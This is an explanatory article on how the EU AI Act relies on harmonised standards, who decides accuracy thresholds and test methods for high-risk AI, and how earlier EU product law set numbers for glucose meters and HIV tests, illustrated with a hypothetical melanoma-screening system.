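# How AI evaluation methods become European harmonised standards and who decides their thresholds

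## How EU law relies on harmonised standards for AI

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since 1 August 2024, sets legal requirements for AI systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Most of these requirements are general. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. The legislators left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which private European standards bodies draft at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support a particular law. Following them is voluntary, but once the Commission cites a standard by publishing its reference in the EU's Official Journal, systems that follow it gain a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must presume that those systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

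### Requirements in the law, detail in the standards

The arrangement comes from product safety law. Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to write technical specifications into its directives product by product, and member states could spend years agreeing on a single one. In 1985 the Council, made up of member states' ministers, adopted a resolution on a "New Approach". Directives would state only essential requirements, meaning the results a product has to achieve, and the European standards bodies would work out the technical means. A manufacturer could still choose other means if it could show that the product met the requirements. In 2008 the EU added common rules on certification and on market surveillance, the checks that national authorities make on products already on sale. The system has since been called the New Legislative Framework.

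*Making digital regulation work* (2025), a study of technical standards under the AI Act, explains that the EU extended the use of harmonised standards to AI because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are deliberately abstract and firms find them hard to apply as written. Older product laws deal mostly with physical safety, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. The people drafting AI standards therefore have to express in technical terms legal ideas that standards for toys or lifts seldom address.

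A separate law, Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, governs the standards bodies. It provides the legal basis for using European standards, helps to finance them, and sets rules on transparency and participation (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, which aims to cut the average time for producing a standard from six years to four, partly by setting clearer deadlines and letting other standards organisations contribute (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The replacement was still a proposal on 3 December 2026 (Small Business Standards, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026), so for now the 2012 regulation still governs the development of AI standards. The New Legislative Framework is also under review,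 and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes three Commission initiatives, on standardisation, the framework and market surveillance, grouped under the label "European product act".

### Which AI systems count as high-risk

Harmonised standards for AI matter mainly to high-risk systems, which Article 6 of the AI Act defines in two ways. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, under one of the EU laws in Annex I, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. An AI component in a surgical robot is a typical case. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration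 of justice. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or rates people's credit.

Some systems in those eight areas are not high-risk. A provider may conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document that conclusion and register the system. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

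The "Digital Omnibus on AI", Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, amended the AI Act and narrowed the product route. AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The Act's high-risk requirements also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those made for the AI Act.

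The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The original dates, which the European Commission (2025) was still giving in October 2025, were 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The dates are now:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses in Annex III;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in the products that Annex I covers.

In the amendment's recitals, the legislators give the delayed preparation of standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the change. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

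### The organisations involved

The Commission requests standards, checks them against the law and decides whether to cite them. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Since the 2026 amendment, it also supervises many of the systems built on such a model when the same company or group makes both the model and the system.

Three private organisations are recognised as European standards bodies. CEN covers most industrial sectors, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI covers telecommunications. The Commission addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, which had set up a joint technical committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to draft AI standards. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. These national bodies appoint the experts who draft the standards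 and then vote on the drafts, so an engineer or campaigner who wants to join JTC 21 normally applies to the standards body in their own country.

A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A notified body is an independent testing or certification organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale.

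The standardisation request, the Commission's formal order to the standards bodies, dates from May 2023. It covers ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline, as updated on 21 October 2026. The timeline lists one harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, as published in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

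### Harmonised standards and their neighbours

Several other kinds of document resemble harmonised standards, and some have similar contents. They differ in who writes them and in the legal benefit a provider gets from following them.

| Document | Who writes it | Legal effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity, from citation onwards |
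| Ordinary European standard | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, without such a request | None of its own |
| ISO or IEC standard | The international standards bodies | None of its own |
| Common specification | The Commission, in a legal act | Presumption of conformity |
| Guideline | The Commission | An explanation of the law, with no presumption |
| Code of practice | Experts and stakeholders, with the Commission's support | A way to demonstrate compliance, with no presumption |

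Harmonised standards are easy to confuse with ordinary European standards because both carry the letters EN and come from the same committees. A harmonised standard is one the Commission has requested, and it has legal effect only once the Commission cites it. Between publication by CEN and CENELEC and that citation, anyone can buy and apply the standard, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

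Many companies already use international standards, and CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO standard as a European one. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the AI standards that it prefers to build on international work. For quality management, however, it asked for a new standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, helps an organisation set up a management system for AI, but the Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may well have done much of the necessary work, but it cannot use that certificate to invoke the presumption of conformity.

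A common specification has much the same legal effect as a cited standard, but the Commission can write it without the standards bodies' agreement. *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standardisation, classifies common specifications as implementing acts, which are laws made by the Commission.

### What the presumption of conformity does

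Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system is presumed to meet the Act's requirements if it conforms to all or part of a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only as far as the standard covers those requirements. For example, a provider that follows a published standard on data quality gets no presumption that its system meets the requirements on human oversight.

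Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Without a harmonised standard, it has to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for that purpose, choose a way to measure it, and explain in its technical documentation why the result satisfies the Act. An authority may disagree with any of those choices. If the company has followed a cited standard on accuracy, it is presumed to conform. The Commission says this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the public authorities, who can still challenge the company but have to disprove conformity.

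This is the main reason firms follow standards that the law leaves voluntary. A company that prefers its own method must pay to design it and risks having a regulator, or later a court, reject it. A large company with its own testing department may accept that risk, particularly if its methods are better than those in the standard. A small company has little practical choice but to follow the standard.

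This is also why the contents of a standard matter so much. If a cited standard set an accuracy test and a passing score, a provider whose system passed would have little legal reason to do more, and an authority that thought the score too low would have to argue against a document the Commission had approved.

Article 40 also extends the presumption to general-purpose AI models, but this currently has no practical effect. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for them and was pointing their providers to a code of practice instead.

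### When a missing standard brings in a notified body

For some systems, whether the provider follows a standard also determines who checks the system before it goes on sale. Article 43 sets out two main procedures for this check, called a conformity assessment, for the uses in Annex III. The provider either examines its own quality management and technical documentation and declares that the system complies, which is called internal control, or has a notified body examine both.

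In all seven Annex III areas other than biometrics, the provider always uses internal control. A company selling exam-scoring or credit-rating software needs no outside approval, whether or not it has followed a standard. The Commission can change this, but under current law an authority may not see the provider's evidence until the system is already in use.

The rules differ for biometrics, a category that covers remote biometric identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), emotion recognition, and systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics. The text in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A provider in this category may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications. It must use a notified body if it has applied neither, or only part of a standard,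 or if neither exists. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body assesses only the restricted part. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

So a provider in this field can avoid an outside assessment by following the standards, which is a stronger incentive than the presumption alone. This option is not yet available because Article 43 refers to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, which belongs to a different section. If the high-risk rules had applied that month, every provider of such a biometric system would have needed an outside assessment.

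Products under Annex I follow the procedure in their own sector's law, with the AI requirements added to it. Some of those laws, such as EU toy law, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2. If even one requirement is not covered, such as robustness, the manufacturer needs a notified body.

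## What an evaluation method and a threshold are, and what the AI Act fixes

A harmonised standard on accuracy has to turn the word "appropriate" in Article 15 into something a tester can check, which requires an evaluation method and a threshold. The evaluation method is the whole procedure of a test: the task, the data, the conditions, the quantity the tester computes from the results (the metric) and the treatment of uncertainty. The threshold is the value of the metric at which a system counts as good enough. Whoever controls the method can often turn a pass into a fail without changing the threshold.

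Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, use the word "techno-normative" for the choices that go into a test. The choices look technical, but each contains a judgement about which errors people should have to accept. Their running example is software that examines photographs of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and it will serve here too. Suppose such a system finds 92 of 100 melanomas in a test, and the threshold is 90%. (The system and all its figures are imaginary.)

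### The choices inside a test

The tester first has to decide which property to measure. "Finding melanoma" could mean finding any melanoma, or finding it early enough for treatment to work well. Suppose 30 of the 100 cases are at an early stage and all eight misses are among them. The system has then found only 22 of the 30 early cases, or 73%, so it fails as a detector of early melanoma even though it passes as a detector of melanoma in general. The choice is harder for software that ranks job applicants, because no test comparable to a biopsy can show who is a good employee. A tester could compare the ranking with recruiters' past decisions or with the later performance of the people hired, and a system that copies recruiters' habits may do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

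The test data must be new to the system and reflect the people and conditions it will meet in use. Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the share of a group, such as women or sick people, the same in the training and test data. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that this gets difficult with several characteristics at once. A developer who wants the right mix of gender, ethnicity, age and diagnosis must either have a very large dataset or accept an imperfect mix. An imperfect mix may match each characteristic separately and still include hardly any black women, in which case the test gives almost no information about how the system performs for them.

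The result also depends on whether the tester counts photographs or patients. Suppose the 100 melanomas are 100 photographs of 50 patients, two each, and the eight misses belong to eight different patients. If one flagged photograph is enough to send a patient to a doctor, the system has caught all 50 patients. If the tester counts a patient only when the system flags both photographs, it has caught 42, or 84%, and fails.

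The metric depends on what the tester does with the healthy people in the test. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 people, 100 have melanoma, and the system wrongly flags 990 of the other 9,900. The table compares this system with two useless ones, one that flags nobody and one that flags everybody.

| Metric | What it measures | Screening system | Flags nobody | Flags everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
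| Recall | Share of true cases found | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who have melanoma | 8.5% | undefined | 1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | 90.0% | 99% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the success rates for sick and healthy people | 91% | 50% | 50% |

The system that flags nobody has the best accuracy of the three, since 99% of the people are healthy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make this point about a skin cancer app whose makers advertised an accuracy of 99.8%: a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well in the general population. A threshold on recall alone has the opposite weakness, because a system that flags everybody passes it. Providers can move a real system in that direction quite easily. Software of this kind usually gives each photograph a score and flags those above some cut-off, and a lower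 cut-off catches more melanomas at the price of more false alarms. (Engineers often call this cut-off a threshold as well. It is a setting inside the product and has nothing to do with the pass mark.)

So a sensible test needs at least two metrics, and someone has to balance them. One option is a combined score such as the F-score, which merges precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

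The screening system scores 15.6% with $\beta=1$ and 31% with $\beta=2$, which favours recall. Few readers could tell from either figure how many cancers the system misses. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also point out that the effect of $\beta$ is not linear, which makes it hard for an outsider to work out afterwards which errors the developer cared about.

Another option is to state how many false alarms one missed melanoma is worth. The screening system misses 8 melanomas and raises 990 false alarms. Compared with a rival that misses 3 and raises 1,400 false alarms, it scores better if a missed melanoma counts for less than 82 false alarms, and worse if it counts for more. This method makes the trade-off explicit, but it assumes that a patient's death and a clinic's workload can be measured on one scale, which many ethicists would dispute. A tester who refuses to combine the metrics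 has to set a separate threshold for each, and choosing those thresholds requires the same judgement.

### How sure the tester has to be

The 100 melanomas are a sample, and another 100 would give a somewhat different score. A weak system can therefore pass by luck. One that finds 88% of melanomas in the long run would find 90 or more in a random 100 about one time in three. A rule for uncertainty determines how the tester deals with this variation.

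One common rule uses a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that in about 95 of 100 repeated tests it would contain the system's long-run rate. For a proportion, statisticians often use the Wilson interval. If $\hat p$ is the share found, $n$ the number of cases and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

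For 92 out of 100, this gives about 85.0% to 95.9%. The system passes if the 90% threshold applies to the raw score, but fails if the lower end of the interval has to reach 90%. With 920 found out of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 90.2% to 93.5%, and the system passes under both rules, although its score is still 92%.

The stricter rule can fail systems that meet the threshold. On 100 cases, a system now has to find 96. A system with a long-run rate of 92%, which is above the threshold, would do so only about one time in eleven. Its provider can improve the odds by testing on more cases, which is easy for a company with access to hospital archives but hard for a start-up working on a rare disease.

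"A 95% interval" is not a complete instruction, because the result also depends on the formula used. A simpler textbook formula than Wilson's takes the score plus or minus $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For a system that finds 95 of 100, this gives a lower end of 90.7%, which passes, while the Wilson interval starts at 88.8%, which fails. At a 90% confidence level, the Wilson interval starts at 90.1%, which passes.

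Machine learning testers usually use bootstrapping instead. They draw many new test sets at random from the existing data and measure how much the score varies between them. None of these techniques can correct for a bad sample. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that if a group of patients is nearly absent from the data, both the score and the interval around it may be wrong for that group.

### Whose score counts

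The 100 melanomas might be split between two groups of patients, with 80 in one and 20 in the other. If the system misses four in each group, it finds 95% in the larger group and 80% in the smaller one, which might be people with dark skin or people over 75. Overall, it has still found 92 of the 100.

The system passes if the threshold applies to everyone together, but fails if it applies to each group separately. It also fails if the tester averages the two groups' rates with equal weight, which gives 87.5%. The overall score also depends on the mix of patients. With these two rates, it stays at or above 90% only if the smaller group supplies no more than a third of the cases. A provider who tests in a clinic with few patients from that group therefore gets a higher overall score for the same software.

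The technical documentation required by the European Commission's *Annex 4* page includes the system's overall expected accuracy and its accuracy for the specific persons or groups on whom the provider intends it to be used. The provider would therefore have to report the 80% as well as the 92%, but this reporting duty does not make the 90% apply to either figure.

A law's aim of preventing discrimination is a strong reason to apply the threshold to each group, because in an overall score, successes in the large group can offset misses in the small one. But a group of 20 is too small to give a precise result. The Wilson interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58.4% to 91.9%, so the test does not even establish that the system is below 90% for these patients. Under the lower-end rule, no system could pass on a group of 20, because even a perfect score has a lower end of only 83.9%. Reaching 90%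 takes at least 35 cases, all of them found.

Raw scores for many small groups cause the reverse problem. A system that truly finds 92% of cases in every group, tested on ten groups of 20 cases each, would score below 90% in at least one group about nine times out of ten, by chance alone. A threshold for each group therefore makes sense only if somebody also specifies the groups and a minimum number of cases for each.

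### Four places for the number

Somebody also has to choose the 90% threshold. It can be set in four places, and which one is used matters a good deal to a provider whose system scores 88%.

If Parliament and the Council write 90% into the law, that provider cannot legally sell the system, regardless of context. Changing the figure generally takes new legislation.

The Commission could instead set the figure in its own act, such as a common specification, which it can revise faster than the legislators can amend a law. The provider at 88% would then lose the presumption of conformity, though it could still try to show by other means that its system meets the legal requirement.

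If the threshold is in a harmonised standard, JTC 21 and the national standards bodies decide it, subject to the Commission citing the standard. The consequence for the provider is similar, in that it has to explain to an authority why 88% is appropriate when a cited standard sets 90%.

The last option is to let the provider set the threshold. A company that expects to score 88% can choose 85%, write down its reasons and pass. An authority may reject those reasons, but it has no official figure to cite.

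Lawmakers can also put the number in the law and the test method in a standard, as EU toy law does with its limits for metals such as lead. This works only if the standard specifies the method precisely. If the law set the threshold at 90% but the standard left the data, the groups and the interval open, the provider of the melanoma system above could determine whether it passed by choosing them.

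### What Articles 9 and 15 require

The AI Act requires thresholds for high-risk systems but sets no accuracy figure. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose, according to Article 9(8) in the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. They may test at any point during development, but must test before the system goes on sale or into service.

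The words "prior defined" in Article 9 rule out the most obvious trick, seeing the 92 first and then announcing a threshold of 90%. But the article doesn't require the provider to file the threshold with anyone before the test. The documentation rules offer some protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex IV* (2024) requires providers to keep test logs and requires the people responsible to date and sign the test reports. An inspector can compare those dates with the date on the document that fixes the threshold, if the provider has dated it.

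"Probabilistic" is harder to interpret, and Article 9 does not define it. It may mean a limit on a rate, such as finding at least 90% of cases, or it may mean that the provider must show with a given probability that the true rate is above the limit. The melanoma system passes on the first reading but, with only 100 cases, fails on the second. A standard could specify which reading applies without setting any threshold values.

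Article 9(5) gives a kind of principle for the value. The risk that remains after the provider has taken its safety measures must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The paragraph does not specify who judges this, but the provider runs the risk management system and so judges it first. Under Article 9(6), testing serves to find the right safety measures, so a product that tests poorly need not be abandoned. The provider may redesign it, add a check by a doctor or narrow its intended purpose.

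The provider controls that last option, because it specifies the intended purpose. The maker of the melanoma software could state that the product is not for the group in which it finds only 80% of melanomas. The relevant score would then be 95%. Article 9(2) limits this, because the provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a busy clinic may well use the software on all its patients.

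The first paragraph of Article 15, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle. The April 2026 version of that page predates the summer's amendment, but the first three paragraphs are the same in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, which already shows the postponed dates. According to *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage without binding force that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. A score that was appropriate in 2027 may therefore be too low a few years later, even if the law and the product stay the same.

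Article 15(2) says the Commission must "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies, together with bodies such as metrology institutes, which specialise in the science of measurement. It does not require the Commission to adopt a benchmark, and it addresses how to measure the appropriate level without setting that level. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was developing such benchmarks or what form they would take.

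Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must give the level against which the provider tested and validated the system, the level a user can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that level. A hospital that buys the melanoma software can therefore read how accurate it should be. It can compare two products only if both providers used the same metric and similar data, which Article 15(3) does not require. A provider that declares 60% accuracy complies with Article 15(3), but may still breach Article 15(1) if that level is too low.

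### What the Commission asked for in section 2.6

The Commission has not ordered the standards bodies to supply the numbers that the Act leaves out. The order now in force is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced the request of May 2023 and expires on 28 February 2027. Its section 2.6 covers accuracy in four short paragraphs.

The accuracy standards must first support a narrow duty, the Article 15(3) duty to declare accuracy levels. The neighbouring sections on robustness and cybersecurity require standards that cover every element of the corresponding paragraph of Article 15. The wider duty to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy is covered by the next paragraph of section 2.6, and by a general instruction that the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity must together meet Article 15(1).

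The central sentence contains two requirements that are hard to reconcile. The standards must contain specifications "ensuring an appropriate level of accuracy", which seems to prescribe a result. But they must also require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of" metrics and levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so the provider selects the levels. The two requirements are compatible only if the standard constrains that selection enough for a careful provider to arrive at an appropriate level.

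The "validation" in that sentence is also limited to what the provider must do for its own system. In technical validation of a method, by contrast, independent laboratories check that the method measures what it should and gives the same result when different people use it. Section 2.6 does not oblige the standards bodies to collect such evidence for the methods they put into a standard.

The section then defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. "Statistical accuracy", the share of right answers, is only one possible metric. This definition sensibly keeps providers from treating the 99% statistical accuracy of a system that flags nobody as an achievement. It also requires someone to decide what the task is, which is the first choice in any test.

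Only the last paragraph of section 2.6 deals with numbers. It requires the standards to establish, "where justified", tools and metrics to measure accuracy "against suitably defined levels" for certain AI systems, in view of their intended purpose. This is the closest the request comes to requiring thresholds, but it leaves open who defines the levels, which could equally be JTC 21 or the provider. Section 2.6 also gives no test for when a specific set of metrics is justified, so JTC 21 makes that decision in the first instance. JTC 21 could therefore argue with some force that a standard without any thresholds meets the requirements of section 2.6.

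Other parts of the request support a firmer approach. Where applicable, harmonised standards must include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". A clause requiring providers only to choose a suitable threshold would hardly qualify, but one requiring them to set it in writing before the test and compare it with the performance of existing practice might. The request also allows standards for particular sectors and, where the Act's requirements call for it, for particular uses in biometrics. According to the request, however, a standard for every intended purpose is not always possible. In that case, standards must at least provide a range of technical options from which the manufacturer can choose.

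The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, took much the same view in 2024. Its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* says it may not be possible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Standards should mainly aim to set general requirements which ensure that whatever the provider selects is "demonstrably appropriate and effective". The brief also warns that documents containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity, and that a large number of abstract or open requirements would be harmful. Drafters who don't set numerical thresholds therefore have to set strict procedural requirements.

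### A fixed number or the provider's choice

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, favour threshold-based standards for some of the high-risk requirements. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association, so he has both expertise and a stake in the industry. The three authors compare thresholds with rules that prescribe techniques. A standard that sets only the required performance lets engineers choose the cheapest or most inventive way to reach it, whereas prescribing a technique may exclude better ones. They also describe a German project on machine-readable standards, which would let software check other software automatically, and such checks are much easier to build when the standard sets a number.

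The better argument for a fixed number, though, is that a threshold set from outside keeps the provider from choosing one that its product already meets. The provider earns money when its system passes, and a patient whose melanoma the software misses had no part in choosing the threshold. An authority with few specialists can also verify a score more easily than it can assess a long justification. Small companies might welcome a fixed number too, because they would not have to devise and defend their own.

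Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues write that uniform thresholds "cannot work" because high-risk uses vary so much. Their example is melanoma software, whose required performance depends on its role. If a hospital uses it in place of a dermatologist's yearly examination of high-risk patients, it should do better than dermatologists. If it supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower level of performance may be enough. If it sorts patients so that the most likely cases see a specialist first, it may be useful even if it performs worse than the existing procedure. One could also argue for a higher threshold for software than for humans, because patients may find it harder to contest a machine's decision.

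This argument is convincing against a single threshold for all high-risk AI, or for all melanoma software, but much less so against a threshold for software in one role. When the software replaces a dermatologist, the authors themselves supply a minimum, which is the dermatologist's own performance. Someone must still choose between the average dermatologist and the best one, and a committee can do that at least as well as a company can. The authors doubt that even standards for particular tasks will give explicit guidance on such questions, because standards bodies usually avoid hard value judgements and scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates. They are probably right about what committees will do, but that does not show that a numerical threshold would be unworkable.

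Other objections to fixed thresholds are more practical. A fixed threshold weakens the legal incentive to do better than the pass mark, and it can become outdated as the technology changes because committees are slow to revise standards. Setting one well also takes knowledge. Kilian and colleagues, who want thresholds, say that committees must have deep technical expertise to set them, and conclude that more technical experts have to take part in the drafting.

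Leaving the choice to the provider avoids most of these problems. The provider knows the system, its users and its data better than a committee does, and it can make the threshold stricter every year. For an entirely new use, with no existing practice to compare, the provider may be the only one able to propose a figure. But few outsiders can check the choice, because most providers assess their own systems, and outside auditors and authorities may have limited access and resources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that compliance could then come to mean comparing models with one another, as developers do in machine learning research, with little attention to the harm a model might do in a particular setting. They want providers to document how they arrived at the threshold. Documentation helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the threshold is a good one.

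The JRC's formula lies between the two positions. It lets the provider choose the threshold but requires it to show that the choice is appropriate, so the formula's value depends on what evidence a standard accepts. Suppose a standard contained no number but required the provider to report misses and false alarms separately, apply its threshold to every relevant group, and use the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval. A provider that chose 90% for the melanoma system, which scored 92 out of 100, would fail in both the larger and the smaller group. It could still pass by choosing 58% before the test, since the smaller group's interval starts at 58.4%. But it would then have to justify in writing why a threshold that allows the software to miss about four in ten melanomas is appropriate for detecting cancer.

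## Who set the numbers in earlier product law

EU law set pass marks for measured performance long before the AI Act. In the six cases in the table, the same people did not always choose both the test method and the pass mark. Only three of the cases belong to the New Legislative Framework proper.

| Case | Who chose the method | Who chose the number | New Legislative Framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
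| Blood glucose meters | An ISO committee | The same committee | Yes |
| HIV tests | The Commission | The Commission | Yes |
| Biometric checks at the border | The Commission | The Commission | No, border law |
| Fire classes of building products | European standards bodies | The Commission and the member states | No, a separate system with its own CE marking rules |
| Acceptable risk of medical devices | An ISO committee, in outline | The manufacturer | Yes |
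| Energy label for vacuum cleaners | CENELEC, minus a test the Commission left out | The Commission | No, energy labelling law |

### Blood glucose meters

People with diabetes use home glucose meters to decide how much insulin to inject, so a wrong reading can lead to a dangerous dose. EN ISO 15197 sets the accuracy these meters need. An ISO committee wrote the standard, and CEN approved the 2013 text for Europe "without any modification", according to the endorsement notice in CEN's *EN ISO 15197:2015* (2015). The ISO committee therefore chose both the test method and the accuracy threshold, and CEN only decided whether to accept them.

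The tester takes blood from at least 100 people and compares the meter's readings with laboratory values. At least 95% of all the readings must be close to the laboratory value, meaning within 15 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) if the blood contains less than 100 mg/dL of glucose, and within 15% if it contains more. Also, 99% of the readings must fall in zones where the error would have little or no effect on the patient's health.

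The change from a fixed distance to a percentage matters a lot to patients. Doctors usually define low blood sugar as below 70 mg/dL. If a patient's true value is 60, the fixed distance allows a reading of 75, which looks normal. A limit of 15% would have allowed readings only up to 69.

The 2003 edition had allowed deviations of 20% at higher concentrations, and the committee tightened that figure after ten years. The contents list of SAI Global's *BS EN ISO 15197:2015* (2015) includes an annex with the reasons for the performance requirements, but patients have to buy the standard to read them. The US Food and Drug Administration did not find the ISO criteria strict enough. It recommends that makers of home meters show 95% of readings within 15% of the laboratory value, and 99% within 20%, over the whole measuring range. Two expert bodies thus chose different numbers for the same kind of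 device after looking at the same kind of evidence, and the numbers differ mainly for low blood sugar.

The Commission did cite the European version, as number 26 on the list in its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/439* (2020), which covers standards supporting the 1998 directive on in vitro diagnostic devices (tests on samples such as blood). But under Article 3 of that decision, none of the listed standards gives a presumption of conformity with Regulation (EU) 2017/746, the directive's successor, and the decision applied only until 26 May 2024. The Commission began a separate list for the new regulation with its *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1195* (2021), so the legal benefit of meeting a standard's threshold can disappear even when the threshold hasn't changed.

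### HIV tests

The European Commission wrote both the method and the numbers for tests that detect HIV in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which sets common specifications for certain diagnostic tests in class D, the highest risk class. An error in this class can send infected blood to a hospital. The Commission explains in the recitals that it acted because harmonised standards did not exist for some of the legal requirements and because the risk to public health was significant. It consulted the Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of experts from the member states, and a committee of member state representatives gave its opinion on the text.

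Decision 2002/364/EC already contained *Common Technical Specifications (CTS) for In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices*, which required virus tests to reach the sensitivity and specificity listed in their tables. Sensitivity means recall, and specificity is the share of uninfected specimens that a test clears. According to the recitals of the 2022 regulation, the Commission took the old specifications into account and updated them to the state of the art where necessary. The recitals do not give the evidence behind any particular figure.

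A manufacturer of a laboratory screening test for HIV antibodies must test at least 400 specimens positive for HIV-1 and 100 positive for HIV-2, the two types of the virus, and the test must detect all of them. It must also correctly return a negative result for at least 99.5% of at least 5,000 blood donors. For rapid tests, the minimums are 99% and 1,000 donors.

The annexes also settle most of the same kinds of choices that decide whether the melanoma software in the earlier example passes. The donations must be consecutive and come from at least two donation centres, so the manufacturer cannot pick easy cases. The population must be equivalent to Europe's. The manufacturer has to run the new test side by side with a state-of-the-art one, and if the two disagree, the regulation lists ways to find out which is right, such as testing the patient again later. Self-tests have to work when lay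 people use them, including at least 200 who know they are positive.

The main omission is an allowance for uncertainty. The 99.5% threshold applies to the raw score, so a test that wrongly flags exactly 0.5% of donors in the long run would pass only a little more than half the time. The large samples partly make up for this, since a test that detects 500 out of 500 positive specimens has a 95% Wilson interval starting at 99.2%. But the regulation asks for only three specimens of each available HIV-1 subtype, and detecting all three gives an interval starting at 44%. Three specimens would reveal a test that cannot detect a subtype at all, but probably not one that misses a tenth of its cases.

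Even these detailed specifications leave some thresholds open. During seroconversion, the weeks in which an infected person starts to produce antibodies, sensitivity must "represent the state of the art". For tests that look for the virus's genetic material, the same phrase appears instead of a number in almost every row. The central requirement also contains a drafting error. All "true positive" specimens must test positive, but Article 2 defines a true positive as a specimen that the device has classified correctly, so taken literally no test could fail. The intended meaning is obvious, and no sensible authority would accept the literal one, but the error shows that the Commission's experts can make drafting mistakes just as a committee can.

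The manufacturers objected mostly to the requirements for specimens. MedTech Dive reported that their association, MedTech Europe, considered some of these unfeasible because samples were so scarce. For hepatitis C, it apparently could not obtain any samples of genotype 6 from the early stage of infection, and it asked the Commission to concentrate on genotypes 1 to 3. The Commission, which had the final say, kept all six but let manufacturers give a justification if a genotype is unavailable, as its draft had already done. In a disputed passage on hepatitis B, it changed only "sampling" to "specimen taking".

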